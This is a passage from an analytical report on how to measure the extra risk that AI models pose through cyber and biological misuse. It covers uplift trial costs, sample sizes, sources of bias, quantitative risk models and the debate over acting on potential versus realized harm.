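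Other errors make AI's role look smaller than it is. According to Sophos, AI assistance often leaves nothing visible in the data that defenders collect. In one case, its investigators could establish how the attackers had used AI only because the attackers had left their development tools on a device that Sophos could examine. Sophos concludes that the number of AI-assisted attacks is probably higher than any security vendor can prove. That is likely, but the same lack of evidence makes it easy to blame AI for an attack that succeeded because nobody had installed a patch.

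Counts from security companies also have problems. Kobie reports that a Reuters survey of 16 firms found increases in breaches of between 30% and 100%, and that some firms had to turn away victims. Other firms disagreed that the industry was struggling to keep up. The increases also aren't adjusted for the firms' number of customers, which may have grown.

The evidence is strong enough to conclude that AI-assisted attacks became more common in the autumn of 2026 and that some did damage. It doesn't show how many breaches would have happened without AI, and a comparison with RAND's trial would require that number. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI companies and security firms build a shared database linking misuse of AI to malicious activity. If the database matched a banned account's requests to a particular break-in, investigators could see what the attacker asked for, what the model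 contributed and what the victim lost.

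## What trials cost and how long their results last

RAND's cyber trial with chatbots was already out of date when it was published, and any trial that takes months to run risks the same. Researchers can reuse a question set on each new model, but they have to recruit new participants to repeat a trial.

### Money, staff and time

In a post for METR, Luca Righetti, a senior author on the Active Site trial, puts its cost at $1.9 million, which is within the range for biology benchmarks. He estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and puts LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, at $2.9 million.

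A benchmark should cost much less per model than a trial because anyone can rerun it. Righetti replies that much of a benchmark's value came from confirming that models did worse than experts, and that models now beat experts on most benchmarks within months. The annual costs of benchmarks and trials are therefore closer than the costs per model suggest. This argument is fair if the aim is to rule out harm, but less so if the aim is to track progress.

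Righetti thinks finding skilled staff, especially people who can run a trial from day to day, is a bigger obstacle than money. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, designing and piloting the tasks, obtaining ethics approval and recruiting participants. He thinks the next team could work faster by learning from this one.

The schedule is the hardest problem, because companies typically have between a few days and a few weeks from the end of a model's training to its planned release. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, almost six months after the last laboratory session.

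Some of the findings will last longer than others. The AI group's results apply to the models of mid-2025, while the internet group's success rate doesn't depend on which model is newest. Righetti notes that experts had disagreed about that rate before the trial. But even this baseline may go out of date, because web search increasingly involves AI. Active Site had to block the AI summaries that search engines now display, which an attacker would have no reason to do.

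### Regular trials and reversible releases

Righetti doesn't think companies can run a trial for every model. He proposes in-depth trials that each cover several models, about twice a year at first and more often later. Companies would still benchmark every model between trials, and the trials would show what the benchmark scores mean for people. AI companies could pool the funding, or government institutes could run the trials.

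Suppose a trial finds that models scoring 45% on a virology test give beginners little help. Until the next trial, a developer might assume that a new model with a similar score is about as safe, but the trial wouldn't support that assumption for a model that scores 70%. If the next trial finds that models scoring 70% help a lot, developers would learn roughly where help starts to matter. But two trials a year would produce these comparisons slowly, and models with the same score may differ in how well they explain things to a beginner.

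Righetti's argument holds only if the company can reverse the release to a meaningful degree. If a trial finds a problem with a model that runs only on the company's servers, the company can tighten its safeguards, but a developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The argument also fails if the stakes are too high or the next trial is too far away.

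A decision to release a model may also be reversible only briefly. The UK AI Security Institute found that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If the lag is similar in biology, an open model could match the tested one at about the time the trial's results arrive, and tightening the tested model's safeguards would then achieve much less.

Righetti advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, since recent filters for dangerous requests probably took months to build.

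### How many participants a trial needs

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, and researchers often aim for 80%. Suppose they test only for an increase, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if AI makes no difference. The number of people required in each group is then approximately

n = 6.18 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the success rate without AI, p₂ is the rate with AI, and 6.18 follows from the chosen power and false-alarm rate. In the Active Site trial, 6.6% of the internet group completed the core tasks. If AI doubled that to 13.2%, the formula gives 6.18 × 0.176 / 0.00436, or about 250 people per group. The trial had about 77.

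| True effect of AI | Success rate with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times the rate | 9.2% | 1,290 |
| Twice the rate | 13.2% | 250 |
| Three times the rate | 19.8% | 78 |
| Four times the rate | 26.4% | 40 |

The trial was about the right size to detect a tripling. At the success rates Hong and colleagues planned for, 75 people per group would have given 90% power. Even at the rates forecasters expected (12% and 27%), about 83 per group would have been enough for 80% power.

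At the trial's average of about $12,400 per participant, a trial with 500 people would cost $6.2 million. The real figure would probably be lower, since Righetti reports that most of the costs are fixed. Laboratory space is also limited. To have enough workstations, Active Site already ran separate morning and afternoon sessions, with its groups balanced across them.

Easier tasks would also reduce the number of participants needed. Detecting a doubling of the success rate from 30% to 60% takes only about 31 people per group. But an easier task may no longer resemble the difficult work that stops an attacker. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest choosing a task that fits the threat and then adding obstacles, such as a time limit or mislabelled samples, until few people can finish without AI. Success would then be rarer, so the trial would again need more participants.

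### What a null result excludes

The AI group's completion rate was 1.4 percentage points below the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10 points lower to 7 points higher. The interval excludes a gain of 15 points, which Righetti gives as an example of what a future trial might find, but it includes a doubling of the internet group's rate, which would be a gain of 6.6 points.

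Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that an effect is small. They decide before the trial how large a gain they would tolerate, then check whether the results exclude anything larger. The Active Site result would have passed with a limit of ten points but failed with a limit of three. Setting the limit in advance prevents people from deciding afterward that any gain the trial couldn't exclude was harmless.

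A stricter standard of proof would require even more participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, instead of the usual 0.05, on the grounds that false positives in a young field set bad precedents. With a two-sided test at that threshold, detecting a doubling takes about 540 people per group, and a trial with 77 would have less than a 10% chance of detecting it. The threshold is sensible for announcing that AI has an effect but poor for deciding whether to add safeguards, because it makes a trial of fixed size more likely to miss a danger, an error Vaccaro and colleagues consider worse than a false alarm.

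Even a large trial might give a different result if repeated. The forum post *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalyses an experiment in which experienced programmers took about 20% longer with AI tools. If the effects of AI vary as much between trials as those of medical and economic treatments do, a repeat could find that the tools cut the time by as much as 55% or increased it by as much as 193%. That range depends heavily on the comparison with medicine and economics, but it is a good reason not to base a policy on a single result.

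Finding no uplift on the pathway that participants attempted also doesn't rule it out on others. One researcher made this point in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people who have experience of running such trials.

### Sources of bias

More participants would make an estimate more precise but would not remove bias, and one source of bias is participants' inexperience with AI. One of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that a trial can measure how well people use AI now, but a release decision also depends on how well they will use it in a few years. The guidelines recommend measuring participants' experience with AI before assigning them to groups, so that both groups have a similar mix. This makes the comparison fairer, but researchers still can't tell from it what practised users would achieve.

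People in a control group may use AI anyway. In a drug trial, the control group usually can't get the drug, but anyone can open a chatbot at home. Active Site blocked AI on its laptops and its network, and 4 of the 76 people in the internet group still reported occasional use. Leaving them out changed none of the conclusions, though others may have used AI without reporting it. This use makes AI look less helpful than it is. If a fifth of a control group secretly got the full benefit of AI, a true doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% would look like a 1.7-fold increase. After the trial, researchers can let participants admit to using AI without penalty.

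Participants also know which group they are in. The guidelines warn that people without AI may become discouraged and try less hard, which exaggerates AI's benefit, or try harder to prove they don't need it, which hides the benefit.

Trial participants also differ from attackers in motivation. Paskov and colleagues point out that researchers can't recruit the malicious people they most want to understand, so they use students or professionals with different incentives and constraints. Active Site paid its participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. Larger rewards for success might make participants more determined, but they would also give the control group a reason to cheat.

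The AI itself may change during a trial. One interviewee noticed that nominally the same model had begun to refuse more requests. In the Active Site trial, participants with AI gained access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. They all got the new models at the same time, so the comparison with the internet group remained fair, but the result applies to a changing set of models. Companies could make results easier to interpret by guaranteeing access to a fixed version throughout a trial, but the results would apply to an older model by the time people read them.

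There may not be enough experts to run trials with them. SecureBio had 68 experts write its virology test, whereas a trial with the Active Site success rates would need 250 participants per group to detect a doubling. Experts would presumably succeed more often, which would reduce that number. But according to the guidelines, testing whether experts gain more from AI than novices do takes about four times as many participants as measuring an average effect. For short tasks, a trial could need fewer experts if each did some tasks with AI and others without it, as the novices did in part of the study by Zhang and colleagues, but this is hardly practical for eight weeks of laboratory work.

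### Learning more from each trial

Researchers who record only complete success lose most of the information a trial produces. Hong and colleagues also estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further through it. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a procedure into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. Active Site did this in part by supplying the DNA for virus production, so that people who had failed at cloning could still attempt that step. Partial progress is weaker evidence of danger than success, because an attacker who gets further but still fails has made nothing. But it can show that AI is helping before many novices can finish.

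Predictions registered before a trial make it harder to claim afterwards that the result was obvious. They can also help researchers plan, since the forecasters came closer to the actual success rates than the trial's planning assumptions did. A company could also register in advance which result would lead it to strengthen its safeguards.

Transcripts can help explain a result, as they did in the recount of the cloning failures. They may also provide a cheap estimate without a trial. METR's *Notes* describes an analysis of 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff using Claude Code, intended to set an upper limit on how much the tool had raised their productivity. A low limit rules out a large gain, but if the limit is high, researchers still need a comparison group to measure the actual gain.

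### Comparing two models

It is becoming harder to recruit people who will work without AI. METR's first trial with programmers found that AI slowed them down, and METR began a second in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many more developers declined to take part in the second trial because they didn't want to give up AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed to the refusals. Developers who expect the most from AI are the most likely to decline, so the trial probably underestimates how much AI speeds up work. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made the time they recorded for each task unreliable.

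A trial can compare a new AI model with an older one, so that no group has to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active work to make a program for training AI models run faster. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Measuring speed also captures differences that a pass/fail score would miss. But the pilot tested only one task in AI research, and novices in a laboratory might gain much less from the same change of model.

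Short tasks could make uplift tests cheap enough to repeat for every model release. A post on the forum LessWrong, *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, proposes 50 programming tasks averaging an hour each with AI, at a cost of roughly $10,000 per new model. Testing experts in a field such as cybersecurity might cost ten times as much. The proposed method compares the results with estimates of how long the tasks take without AI, so an error in those estimates would distort the measured uplift. Hour-long tasks would also miss the difficulties that novices encounter over weeks in a laboratory.

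Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a gradual increase in danger. A researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this the "boiling frog" problem. Suppose each new model makes people 1.3 times as likely to succeed as the last one, a gain that a small trial would probably miss. After four new models, the success rate would be almost three times as high, even if no trial had found a significant difference. Researchers could detect the increase by comparing every new model with the same old one, if its developer keeps the old one available.

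## Estimating harm from measured potential

Risk models use test results to estimate expected harm. For deliberate misuse, the basic formula multiplies the number of successful attacks by the damage each one does:

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In a hypothetical case, 100 attackers each make two attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. If an AI system raises the success rate to 7%, expected harm rises to $14 million. If the system instead triples the number of attackers, expected harm rises to $30 million. An uplift trial that measures only success rates would not detect the extra attackers, although they add five times as much harm as the higher success rate does. If both changes occurred, expected harm would reach $42 million, because the factors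 multiply.

Expected harm is an average, so very different dangers can have the same value. Ten thefts of $1 million every year and a one-in-1,000 annual chance of a $10 billion disaster both come to $10 million a year. The thefts would show up in crime records within months, but centuries might pass before the disaster happened.

### Adoption by attackers

Benchmarks provide evidence mainly about the chance of success. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that researchers who treat a benchmark score as a measure of risk ignore whether attackers will adopt the capability and how much damage they would do with it. Attackers are more likely to adopt a capability if it cuts their costs, lets them attack many targets at once, requires little skill or helps them get past defences. The damage depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds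 of attack possible, and how many new attackers it brings in.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Language models write such messages cheaply and well. Yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group's count rose gradually until March 2023 and then fell suddenly, which the group attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited phishing. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a benchmark that rewards convincing emails measures the wrong skill.

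The number of reported attacks is a weak test of this, because better emails could make each attack more successful without making attacks more common. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also acknowledge that adoption may be gradual. The rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026 fits that explanation, at least for hacking. Their general point still holds, because strong benchmark results existed well before the rise and nobody could have used them to predict when it would come.

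### Nine models of cybercrime

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate every factor in the formula. They built nine risk models, each for one type of attack, ranging from phishing by an amateur to espionage by a leading state's best hackers. The method works as follows:

1. Researchers estimate each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help.
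2. They choose two benchmarks and rank the tasks by difficulty.
3. Experts imagine an AI system that can solve every task up to a certain difficulty, and estimate each factor for attackers who have it.
4. A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and multiplies them, which produces a distribution of annual losses.

One model covers gangs of about ten people who encrypt a small company's files, steal copies and demand a ransom. Murray and colleagues estimated that, without AI, 10 such gangs each make 200 attempts a year, 6.4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million, for a total of $102 million a year. The 6.4% is the product of the chances of completing each stage, such as 65% for moving between computers inside the network and 90% for collecting the data. The $0.8 million consists of $650,000 for recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom,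 assuming 30% of victims pay about $550,000.

They checked these figures against a published estimate that victims worldwide paid $813 million in ransoms in 2024. If everyone in the trade earned as much as the members of these gangs, the total would be about $600 million. The similarity of the two totals makes a large error less likely, but the $600 million figure depends on their own estimate of how many people are in the trade.

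The link from benchmarks to crime is the most speculative part of the estimates. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws that companies had paid rewards for finding. Murray and colleagues used BountyBench to estimate how often attackers would get into a network, and Cybench to estimate how well they would encrypt the files. They concede that neither benchmark is probably much related to the size of a ransom. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (tricking people), yet the largest estimated increase in harm from the AI systems of the time was in the amateur phishing model. Swanda, who had doubted that AI-written phishing emails mattered much, also worked on this study.

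Expert judgement was also scarce. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For the small-company ransomware model alone, each had to give 50 estimates with ranges, discuss them with the others and then revise them. For the other eight models, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers.

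With the best AI systems of late 2025, estimated harm increased in seven of the nine models and fell in those for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought AI might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Part of the fall was unrelated to AI, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages.

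The ranges were very wide. For small-company ransomware with 2025 AI, the simulated experts' answers implied annual losses of between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion (the 5th and 95th percentiles). The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups' estimates of the chance of completing each stage differed by only 6% on average. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, which uplift trials don't measure.

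Agreement among simulated experts is not evidence that they are right. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares models' estimates with those of 1,321 AI researchers, whose answers to the same question varied five times as much. The simulated experts' bias is also hard to correct, because it doesn't always run in the same direction. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), Claude Opus 4.1 gave systematically higher estimates of cyber risk than a human panel, although it ranked the tasks in the same order.

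Attempts per attacker did not contribute most to the change in harm in any of the nine models. The simulated experts explained that police attention and a lack of infrastructure would limit attackers. The NCSC's account of the later attacks, in autumn 2026, emphasised speed and low cost, which suggests that the simulated experts underestimated the effect on attempts, but it contains no figures to compare with theirs.

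Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They left out defenders' use of AI, assumed attackers could get past any safeguards, and did not separately model rare but enormous losses. They argue that publishing numbers is still useful because experts can then see exactly where they disagree. The comparison of human and simulated experts supports this, because it showed that the estimates of the number of attackers and the damage most need better evidence.

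### A global estimate

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to cybercrime as a whole and estimates that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in harm. That total is proportional to an estimate of what cybercrime already costs, which is about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The researchers chose the other inputs themselves, for illustration.

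About 73% of the added harm comes from phishing, invoice fraud and common malicious software, where defenders also use AI. Anterola and colleagues set the benefit to defenders at zero. If AI defences cancelled three-quarters of the harm from these attacks, the total added harm would fall to $30.7 billion. They strongly defend only one figure, a lower limit of $1 billion for public access, which their calculation exceeds across the whole range of starting estimates. Even that conclusion depends on their assumptions about how much AI helps attackers.

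The evidence on biological weapons was judged too thin to support a numerical estimate. Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice nevertheless have to model the most serious risks with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is no consensus on what those methods are. Nuclear engineers have estimated risk since the 1970s by listing the ways a reactor can fail and working out the probability of each. There is no comparable list for a general-purpose AI system, because people can use it for almost anything.

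### The case for acting on potential harm

When the inputs to a risk model are this uncertain, people disagree about whether to act on its results or wait for evidence of realized harm. The argument for acting early has four premises:

- An engineered epidemic could kill so many people that even one would be intolerable.
- Conclusive evidence of realized harm would arrive only after people had died.
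- Tests can detect dangerous abilities before anyone uses them.
- The precautions would cost less than the harm they are expected to prevent.

Forecasts give some idea of the possible harm. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. Multiplied by 100,000 deaths, that increase of 1.2 percentage points is 1,200 expected deaths a year. Harm on that scale would justify considerable expense, but the estimate rests on expert opinion, and no one can check it against a record of such epidemics.

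Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that passing a test proves that a model has an ability, but failing is not strong evidence that it lacks the ability. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and procedures, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can indicate the latest point at which developers must act, but can't guarantee that a model is safe.

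Misuse depends only on what attackers can get out of a model. This is the best answer to the objection that, if no result can ever reassure, the argument justifies precautions against every model, however weak. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle assess the risk of misuse from an existing model, if they are better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. They think current evaluators fall short, and that the task becomes much harder once attackers have the model's weights. They are more pessimistic about a model that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no evaluator had drawn out.

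The premise about the downsides of precautions deserves more attention than it gets. Filters that block dangerous biology also block some legitimate research, and delaying a model may delay a treatment. These losses are also hard to measure. The argument is strongest for precautions with small downsides, such as monitoring, and weaker for stopping a release altogether, unless the danger is very large.

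### Bottlenecks in biology

Others think researchers have overstated the danger. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the published evidence in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024) and concluded that current AI systems posed no immediate biological risk. They argued that language models told people little they couldn't find online, and that information is only an early requirement, since an attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and then has to release the organism. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials.

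Peppin and colleagues found four studies of whether language models help people plan an attack. The study with the most alarming result, which tested groups of students, didn't compare the models with the internet. RAND and OpenAI made that comparison and found no significant benefit, while Anthropic reported "minor uplift" without publishing its sample size. Peppin and colleagues were right that this was weak evidence of danger, but small studies that find no significant difference are also weak evidence of safety.

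They also reviewed specialised tools that predict or design proteins. They knew of no case of anyone using one to cause harm, and argued that the tools still made basic errors and required expert users. They expected improvements to be slow and irregular because biological data are expensive and often private. The later chatbot trials neither support nor refute this part of their argument, because it doesn't depend on how well chatbots answer questions.

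The premise that models add little to what the internet already provides has not held up for written work, where AI has since helped novices a great deal. The premise about physical bottlenecks has held up better, since the 2025 laboratory trial found no significant benefit. But that trial was small, and many participants failed because they planned badly, which is a problem of information.

A bottleneck also limits risk less than it may seem to. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of making a workable plan and, with such a plan, a 1% chance of carrying it out, for an overall chance of 0.2%. If AI raises the chance of a workable plan to 80%, the overall chance rises to 0.8%. The difficulty of the physical work keeps it below 1%, as Peppin and colleagues would expect, but the risk has quadrupled. Anterola and colleagues add that some barriers have several ways around them. An attacker who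 tries two independent ways to obtain a pathogen, each with a 10% chance of working, has a 19% chance of obtaining it.

Peppin and colleagues' best defense is that nobody has tested the whole chain or shown that AI has helped an actual attacker complete it. Their recommendation to study every stage, not only what a model knows, is still sound. They also warn that reading their review as a dismissal of the risk would be irresponsible. Their conclusion was about the models of 2024, so citing it today to show that AI poses no biological risk goes beyond what they wrote and ignores two years of evidence.

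### Priority for present harms

A critic can also accept that catastrophes are a danger and still object to the attention they get. AI systems already contribute to fraud, sexual abuse and wrongful arrests. These harms have identifiable victims, and a government can check whether a policy reduces them. Yet some of the most expensive trials concern weapons that nobody is known to have made with AI. The critic can therefore argue that, if staff and money are limited, more of both should go to harms that are already happening.

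The premise that work on catastrophes displaces other work is the hardest to establish. A large AI company could pay for a laboratory trial without giving up its work on fraud. Skilled researchers and legislators' attention are scarcer than money, so some displacement is likely, but its size is unknown.

People who prioritize catastrophes can reply that counting incidents gives a small scam the same weight as a massacre. Weighting each harm by its severity could easily reverse the ranking. The best answer is that the severity of a catastrophe is partly a guess, and multiplying a guessed probability by a guessed death toll can produce a number large enough to outweigh any documented harm. A very uncertain estimate may still deserve action, but it shouldn't automatically take precedence over well-established suffering.

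A common scale would help in comparing harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey in which 272 experts judged how severe the harm from 24 kinds of risk might be over five years. The risks included discrimination and loss of privacy as well as misuse. The formula for attacks can also be adapted to sycophancy by counting conversations instead of attempts. In Anthropic's logs, 0.018% of conversations contained signs that a user had acted against their own values. If a service with 100 million conversations a day had the same rate, and each case cost the user $10, the harm would total about $66 million a year. At $1,000 a case, it would be $6.6 billion. Nobody has measured the damage per case, and some of it, such as a lost friendship, is hard to express in dollars, so present harms can be almost as hard to add up as future ones.

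Counts of realized harm are a reasonable basis for policy when a company can notice a harm early and repair it, as with many billing errors. Potential harm is a better guide when such correction is impossible, as in an epidemic. Slow psychological damage is harder to handle, because each case may be small enough to tolerate while the total grows unnoticed.

### What an absence of catastrophe shows

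A period without a catastrophe is evidence against high estimates of risk. If AI gave the world a 50% chance of an engineered epidemic each year, there would be only a 6% chance of going four years without one. But four years without an epidemic barely help distinguish between the experts' two estimates. The chance of seeing none in that time is 99% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and 94% if it is 1.5%. Someone who began by considering the two estimates equally likely should lower the probability of the higher one only from 50% to 49%.

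Four years is too small a sample for the rule of three, but the exact calculation gives an upper bound of 53% on the annual risk. That calculation assumes the risk stayed constant, but the models of 2022 could do much less than those of 2026. The early years are therefore weak evidence about the current risk.

Counting conversations instead of years gives a much larger sample, but it can create false confidence. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that harm that is very unlikely in any one interaction can still be likely over a year. If one conversation in a trillion led to a catastrophe, a service with a billion conversations a day would have about a 31% chance of causing at least one each year. Because the estimates are uncertain, regulators also have to choose between using the upper end of the plausible range, which risks unnecessary restrictions, and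 the lower end, which risks too little protection.

The absence of a catastrophe also doesn't show what prevented it. Perhaps few people want to cause one, physical barriers stopped those who tried, safeguards worked, or the world was lucky. Each explanation supports a different policy. For example, if safeguards prevented an attack, it would be a mistake to remove them because nothing had happened.

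Failed attempts would be more informative. If police caught five groups in a year that had used AI to plan a biological attack, and obtained their chat logs, researchers would know that at least five groups had tried and could see from the logs how far AI had helped each group before it was stopped.
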